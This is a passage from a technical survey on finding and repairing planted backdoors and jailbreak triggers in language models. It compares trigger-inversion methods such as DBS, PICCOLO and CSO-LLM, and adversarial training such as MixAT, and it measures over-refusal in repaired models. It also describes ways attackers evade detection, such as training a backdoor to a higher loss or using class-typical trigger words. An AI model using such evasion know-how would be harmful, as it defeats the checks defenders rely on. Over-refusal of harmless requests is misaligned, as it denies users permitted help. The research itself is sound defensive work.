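to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. If the original model answers a question 98% of the time and the new one 97%, the term for that question is about 0.002. If the new model answers only half the time, it is about 0.6, so large changes cost far more than small ones.

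Sheshadri and colleagues found that a KL penalty generally worked better than mixing in ordinary fine-tuning. For backdoor removal, the frozen copy would usually be the backdoored model itself. That should be safe on prompts without the trigger, where the model behaves normally, but it would preserve the backdoor if the trigger appeared in the ordinary prompts. The Zephyr-7B result shows that too strong a penalty can preserve a model's weaknesses along with its abilities.

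"Sure" is an easy description of an unwanted answer, but many harmless answers also begin with it, so a vector that produces it may well represent general willingness to help. Full examples of the unwanted behaviour, like the insecure code that Zeng's group used, should give a more specific vector, but such a narrow target could miss the behaviour the attacker trained.

The safe answer used in training can also be too broad. Xhonneux and colleagues trained their models to give the same one-sentence refusal every time, whereas Zeng's group used the model's own replies to the untriggered requests. Replies that fit each request seem less likely to teach a blanket refusal, though neither group tested this separately. Xhonneux and colleagues also weakened each part of the loss once it had fallen far enough, so that training didn't keep pushing the model toward refusal after it had learned to refuse.

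Before this training, a defender can check how much δ overlaps with ordinary compliance by computing its cosine with u, the average activation on harmless requests that the model answers minus the average on harmful requests that it refuses. In the three-number example, the cosine with u is 0.86 for the compliance vector and zero for the trigger vector. In a real model, a high cosine suggests a bad vector but doesn't prove it, because a planted jailbreak trigger probably has some overlap too.

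The defender can make some adjustments after training. If the changes are in a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, the defender can multiply the adapter by a number below 1. In the *MIXAT* experiments, values above 1 caused more over-refusal, while values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of utility. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) instead adjusts activations while the model is in use, for requests that look harmful but aren't. This markedly reduced over-refusal in three models of about 7 billion parameters without lowering their general knowledge scores. Both results concern jailbreaks, however, and scaling back a backdoor repair could restore the trigger's effect without the defender noticing.

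### Tests after training

The first test should use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign, which XSTest and OR-Bench are designed to measure. A defender should also add harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the training prompts, since the model that refused "Tell me a story" answered a more polite version.

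A compliance rate of 90% measured on 250 requests has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, but variation between training runs can be much larger. Three runs of MixAT that differed only in their random seed scored 62.8, 74.0 and 88.4 on XSTest. Comparing two settings with one run each could therefore be very misleading, and the defender should test the exact copy of the model they intend to use.

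Capability tests should cover knowledge, mathematics and the model's intended work, and should use the same chat formatting as real conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that experimenters often test safety with this formatting but run MMLU and ARC without it. As a result, a model that refuses almost everything in a chat can still appear capable. The GCG-trained Zephyr model was one example, with an MMLU score almost equal to the original's.

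A high refusal rate doesn't show that the repair made the model safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The defender has to measure refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately.

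Finally, the defender should run the same repair on a clean model of the same type. Zeng and colleagues tested only backdoored models, and planting the backdoor had already damaged some of them. The ordinary training examples may have repaired that damage and hidden new damage from the perturbations. A clean model has no such damage to recover from, so if its XSTest score falls from 98 to 70, the repair changes too much of the model, even if the suspect model's score stays stable.

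## Methods that combine the two searches

Several methods are designed to combine the speed of continuous search with the readable output of token search. Some tie a continuous search to the vocabulary, some search over tokens but use activations to score them, and some place perturbations around real text. A defender could also run the two searches one after the other. Most tests on planted backdoors used text classifiers, while MixAT, which works on chat models, was tested on jailbreaks.

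### Weights over the whole vocabulary

Instead of adjusting an embedding freely, a search can adjust one score wⱼ for each vocabulary item vⱼ and insert a weighted average of all the token embeddings:

$$
e=\sum_j \alpha_j\,E(v_j), \qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)} .
$$

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. They vary smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent works. If one weight reaches 1, the average is a real token that the defender can read. A high temperature λ spreads the weight over many tokens, while a low one puts nearly all of it on the token with the highest score.

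Two methods from 2022 use such weights to find planted backdoors. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DBS, which changes the temperature during the search. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) puts the weights on whole words instead of tokens.

### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "silver", "lake" and "quartz", with the embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The planted trigger is "quartz". The model gives the unwanted answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

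$$
s = 8e_1e_2 - 4 .
$$

The probability is 98% for "quartz" (s = 4) and 2% for either "silver" or "lake" (s = −4). But an equal blend of "silver" and "lake" is (1, 1), which also gives 98%, although neither word works on its own.

A search that gives the words equal weights starts at (⅓, ⅓). The gradient raises the scores of "silver" and "lake" and lowers that of "quartz", so the search moves toward the blend of the two. Projection then returns "silver" or "lake", which are equally close, and both fail. Liu and colleagues describe a real case in which an unconstrained embedding changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences. The nearest word was "lankan", not the planted trigger "immensity", and it worked on only 25% of them.

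DBS lowers the temperature to make the search settle on one word. Suppose the search has reached scores of 2.0 for "silver", 1.8 for "lake" and −3 for "quartz". At a temperature of λ = 1, the blend is 55% "silver" and 45% "lake", and the unwanted answer is still 98% likely. DBS halves the temperature whenever the loss is low. After five halvings, the same scores would put 99.8% of the weight on "silver", and the unwanted answer would be only 2% likely. Further gradient steps may keep the two words balanced for a while, but at lower temperatures a smaller difference in scores is enough to upset the balance.

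When the loss rises like this, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and searches again. If the noise puts "quartz" far enough ahead, lowering the temperature only moves more weight onto "quartz", and the loss stays low. Shen and colleagues rely on the planted trigger having a low loss at every temperature. Any other word that works does too, so DBS can return an alternative trigger instead.

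### Projection at every step

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), measures the loss only at real tokens rather than at a blend of them. It keeps a continuous vector, and at each step it projects the vector onto the nearest token embedding, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the vector. Because the vector isn't reset to the token after each step, small updates can accumulate until its nearest token changes.

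In the three-word example, suppose the vector starts at "silver" and each step is 0.1 times the gradient of −log p. The gradient at "silver" changes only the second number, so the vector moves to (2, 1.6) and then to (2, 3.1), where the nearest word is "lake". The gradient at "lake" changes only the first number, and the next step takes the vector to (3.6, 3.1), where the nearest word is "silver" again. The search keeps alternating between these two words, neither of which works, and moves further from "quartz". It never returns the blend as a solution, but the defender would have to restart it from another point.

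PEZ comes from work on writing prompts automatically. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), for example, runs it for 3,000 steps to find text that matches an image. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a way to look for planted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the 2023 contest in which teams recovered almost none of the triggers.

### How well PICCOLO and DBS find backdoors

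PICCOLO puts its weights on about 7,000 common words because many words consist of several tokens. The trigger "immensity", for example, consists of "im", "men" and "sity". A token-level search over three positions returned "im", "van" and "duty", and no combination of its top candidates worked on more than 70% of sentences. PICCOLO found the trigger because it gives the whole word a single weight, so the three tokens gain or lose weight together. When Liu and colleagues replaced the word weights with token weights, detection accuracy on one set of models fell from 90.7% to 81.9%.

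A long phrase is still too hard to recover this way. One model's trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th, and trying every ordered set of three words from the top 330 would take about 36 million tests.

PICCOLO doesn't need the complete trigger to detect a backdoor. For each highly ranked word, it trains a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal summary of a sentence whether the word is present. The classifier's weights show which dimensions of the summary record that word. PICCOLO also measures how much each dimension affects the attacker's label, multiplies this by the dimension's weight, and adds up the results. A large total means that the model relies on that word's presence to choose the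 label, so PICCOLO flags the model as backdoored.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,839 classifiers, about half of them backdoored, and report an AUROC of around 0.9, against 0.70 for the token-level search. Some of those backdoors responded to a sentence structure and had no fixed trigger words. Reese and colleagues list PICCOLO and DBS among the TrojAI programme's trigger inversion methods for text, and most of the models used to test each method came from that programme.

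DBS did similarly well on its own tests. The table compares its detection accuracy with that of UAT, the first-order token search described earlier. The last column shows how often the planted trigger worked before and after Shen and colleagues trained 20 models per task against the triggers DBS found.

| Task | DBS accuracy | UAT accuracy | Trigger success before and after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
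| Sentiment of reviews | 95.4% | 85.4% | 98.0% → 5.1% |
| Labelling names in text | 91.6% | 89.7% | 95.7% → 3.2% |
| Answering questions from a passage | 90.5% | 78.3% | 99.8% → 9.1% |

DBS took between three and ten minutes per model, and the repairs lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. Without the temperature changes, the continuous search reached an extremely low loss on both clean and backdoored models, as unbounded perturbation searches do on chat models, and so produced many false alarms.

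These accuracies depend on a threshold for the loss, which Shen and colleagues set using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. Someone who has downloaded a single model doesn't have such models to compare against. An attacker can also try to evade detection by training the backdoor to have a higher loss. At the strongest setting Shen and colleagues tried, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, but the trigger worked only about half the time.

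A low loss on a real word doesn't prove tampering either. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding "tomatoes" to film reviews changed an unpoisoned sentiment classifier's answer on 90% of them. They attribute such weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

Both methods also need a target label. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converged on backdoors planted in a pretrained model before fine-tuning, and expects the same of DBS because its search is similar.

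### Token search with a score from activation space

The opposite combination searches only over real tokens but uses activations to evaluate them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* and its successor, *CSO-LLM*, use activations to exclude words like "magnificent", which push a review towards "positive" because of their meaning. Both grow the trigger one token at a time from the 20 best candidates, as described earlier, and add a penalty to the margin, which measures how strongly a candidate pushes the model towards the attacker's label.

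The 2025 version first removes tokens that the model's original public version already associates strongly with a label. It stops when the candidates are three tokens long, then flags the label whose best candidates change unusually many answers with unusually high confidence.

Let φ(x) be the activation for text x at a chosen layer. The penalty for a candidate z and label t is

$$
K_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x\ \text{in class}\ t}\ \cos\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(z)\big),
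$$

which is high when the candidate on its own resembles reviews that really belong to the class.

In all five backdoored copies of Flan-T5-small, "seriously" from the trigger "Tell me seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens. Full three-token results appear for two of the copies. The complete trigger ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". The five backdoored cases were separated from the 15 others in a plot of the detection scores, but nobody had set a threshold beforehand, and ten copies of one small model are a limited test.

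In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues replace the penalty with one based on how the candidate moves the activations of other reviews:

$$
C_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x\ \text{outside}\ t,\ \ x'\ \text{in}\ t}\ \cos\big(\varphi(x,z)-\varphi(x),\ \varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big).
$$

Suppose a negative review has the activation (0, 0) and a positive one has (4, 0). A word that moves the negative review's activation to (3, 1) moves it almost straight towards the positive one, and the cosine between that movement and the direction to the positive review is 0.95. For a trigger that moves it to (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32. The trigger also produces the label "positive", but it receives a lower penalty because it moves the activation in a different direction.

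CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. Li and colleagues also built a continuous version that uses the same score but adds freely adjustable embeddings one at a time, with 200 gradient steps for each. It detects backdoors but returns no text. They tested both versions, along with DBS and PICCOLO, on copies of Qwen3-4B. Each task had 40 backdoored copies and 10 clean ones, and a backdoored copy counted as flagged only if the method also identified the attacker's label.

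| Method | Seven topics: backdoored, clean flagged | Two sentiments: backdoored, clean flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSO, token search | 38 of 40, 1 of 10 | 37 of 40, 0 of 10 |
| CSO, continuous search | 35 of 40, 2 of 10 | 32 of 40, 1 of 10 |
| DBS | 15 of 40, 9 of 10 | 19 of 40, 4 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40, 0 of 10 | 25 of 40, 0 of 10 |

DBS and PICCOLO look much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method and changed some of the settings, for example cutting PICCOLO's trigger length from seven to three. Still, PICCOLO's good result with two labels and near-total failure with seven labels suggest that its threshold does not carry over to new tasks.

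The difference in recovery is even larger. Across the tested models and tasks, the CSO token search found between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of "Tell me seriously", counted in any order, while DBS and PICCOLO seldom found more than five. The recovery counts for Qwen3-4B are identical on the two tasks for CSO and two of the methods compared with it, which is unlikely by chance and may be a copying error. The counts for the other models also show CSO recovering more tokens.

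Like perturbation searches, the method must choose a layer without knowing the trigger. To do this, Li and colleagues make 20 copies of the suspect model. They plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in ten of them and train the other ten on clean data. They then pick the layer where the known trigger moves activations most clearly away from the target class, and the penalty weight that best separates the two groups. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten "clean" copies may still contain it, and the tuning would then count a correct detection as a false alarm.

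An attacker can get around the penalty by choosing a trigger that belongs to the target class, as the failure on "fabulous magnificent" showed, but this makes the backdoor less discreet. In the models with "fabulous magnificent", 20 other positive words substituted for the trigger had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the models with "Tell me seriously".

Both methods need a fixed list of answers, and the experiments in *CSO-LLM* use single-token answers. Li and colleagues expect longer answers from a fixed list to be a simple extension, and call free text a much more ambitious goal. One possible adaptation to chat models would treat compliance as the class and penalise strings that move a harmful request towards harmless requests that the model answers. This might filter out ordinary jailbreaks, but it might also filter out the trigger, since a planted jailbreak trigger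 probably induces some general compliance too.

### Perturbations around real text

*MIXAT* combines the searches to train chat models, with no aim of recovering a trigger. For a harmful request x, let R(x) be a set of rewordings that try to persuade the model to comply. MixAT trains against every point in

$$
\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\},
$$

where δ acts on the token embeddings. Each perturbation therefore starts from a text that may already work as an attack. In half of the training batches, on average, the search starts from a rewording, and in the rest it starts from the plain request.

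A variant called DUALAT trains on the same two ingredients separately:

$$
R(x)\ \cup\ \{\,x+\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}.
$$

It either rewords the plain request or perturbs it, but never perturbs a rewording. Comparing it with MixAT shows whether combining the two in one example adds anything.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The second column is the share of 40 harmful prompts on which at least one of the attacks worked. Where a cell has two values, they come from a released model and a retrained copy.

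| Training | At least one attack works | GCG works | XSTest compliance | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 85.0% | 98.8% | – |
| Embedding perturbations | 70.0%, 67.5% | 5.0%, 12.5% | 50.8%, 50.0% | $20 |
| Rewordings | 77.5% | 55.0% | 94.0% | $9 |
| DUALAT | 22.5% | 10.0% | 47.2% | Not given |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5% | 2.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

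(The text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% for the main result instead of 15.0%, a difference of one prompt.)

Most of the gain comes from using both kinds of example, since even DUALAT does far better than either kind alone. MixAT does better than DUALAT on both models, but only by three prompts out of 40 on this one and five on Llama-3-8B, where the rates were 25.0% and 37.5%, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

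MixAT used little compute partly because it ran for only 300 steps, while the training with embedding perturbations ran for 760. Each MixAT step took about 50% longer on the same two GPUs, though. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the examples raised the total about sevenfold, which agrees with the earlier evidence that token search uses most of the compute.

MixAT also causes the over-refusal described in the previous section. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the share of prompts that at least one attack could break from 90.0% to 25.0%, but the XSTest score fell from 98.0 to 40.0, which means the model refused 150 of the 250 harmless requests, up from five. After MixAT, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored 40.4 and 47.2 on XSTest. Starting from stronger attacks makes the model safer against attacks it hasn't seen, but doesn't teach it to recognize harmless requests.

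These results all concern jailbreaks. The nearest equivalent for backdoors is the repair by Sheshadri's group that used both latent perturbations and proxy triggers, where the proxy triggers helped only a little. In one *MIXAT* experiment, the share of prompts that at least one attack could break doubled on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B when training used attacks generated once, on the original model. The proxy triggers were also fixed before training began, which may help explain their small effect. A defender could test this by searching for new strings every few hundred steps, but would have to run the token search many times.

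### A vector first, then a string

In a staged procedure, the defender first finds a perturbation δ that produces the unwanted behaviour and then looks for a string z that has a similar effect on the activations. If h(x) is the activation for prompt x at the layer where δ acts, the second stage could maximise

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(x_i+z)-h(x_i),\ \delta\big)
$$

using GCG's shortlists and test runs.

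*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) discusses this kind of matching for steering vectors in general. It describes an earlier method, Steering-SSR, which looks for a suffix whose activations match those under a steering vector. Steering-SSR scores the match by cosine similarity, and the alternative is squared distance.

The choice between squared distance and cosine similarity matters because the length of δ depends largely on the norm bound and on when the search stopped. Suppose δ is (0, 8), the planted trigger shifts activations by (0, 3), and another string shifts them by (4, 7). Squared distance ranks the other string first, because it is 4.1 from δ and the trigger is 5 away. Cosine similarity ranks the trigger first, with a score of 1 compared with 0.87. But a string that moves the activations a tiny distance in the right direction also has a cosine similarity of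 1, even if it has no effect on the answer, so the defender still has to measure the attack success rate.

Matching activations takes less computation per run than running GCG on the answer, and it needs no target answer. A search that matches layer 9 of a 32-layer model can stop each run there, after little more than a quarter of the computation. Matching activations may also detect partial progress. If one correct token of a five-token trigger moves the activations slightly towards δ but leaves the answer unchanged, the staged search would detect the improvement, while GCG's usual loss would not. This requires the early layers to respond to part of a trigger, and they may not if the backdoor was trained to ignore incomplete triggers.

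The main risk is that an error in the first stage carries over to the second. If δ is a general compliance vector, the best-matching string will be an ordinary jailbreak, and a close match will make it look more like the trigger than it should. A defender could reduce this risk by first removing from δ the part that the same search also finds in clean models. No prompt reproduces a perturbed state exactly, so the second stage should not require a perfect match.

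For classifiers, the two versions of CSO allow a simpler kind of staging, in which the continuous search passes only the suspected label to the token search. On a model with 600 million parameters and two labels, the continuous search took 20 minutes and the token search took 1,400. The token search takes about as long for each label, so searching only the suspected one should take about 700 minutes. If ten of 100 models look suspicious, staging would take roughly six days on one GPU, compared with 97 days for running the full token search on every model. Staging would miss any backdoor that the continuous search misses, which was 13 of 80 in the Qwen3-4B tests.

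Imitating a steering vector with text is a different task from recovering a trigger, so success at the first is weak evidence that a method can do the second. Researchers could test trigger recovery directly by planting known triggers in a chat model and comparing staged search with ordinary GCG, using the same amount of computation for each.
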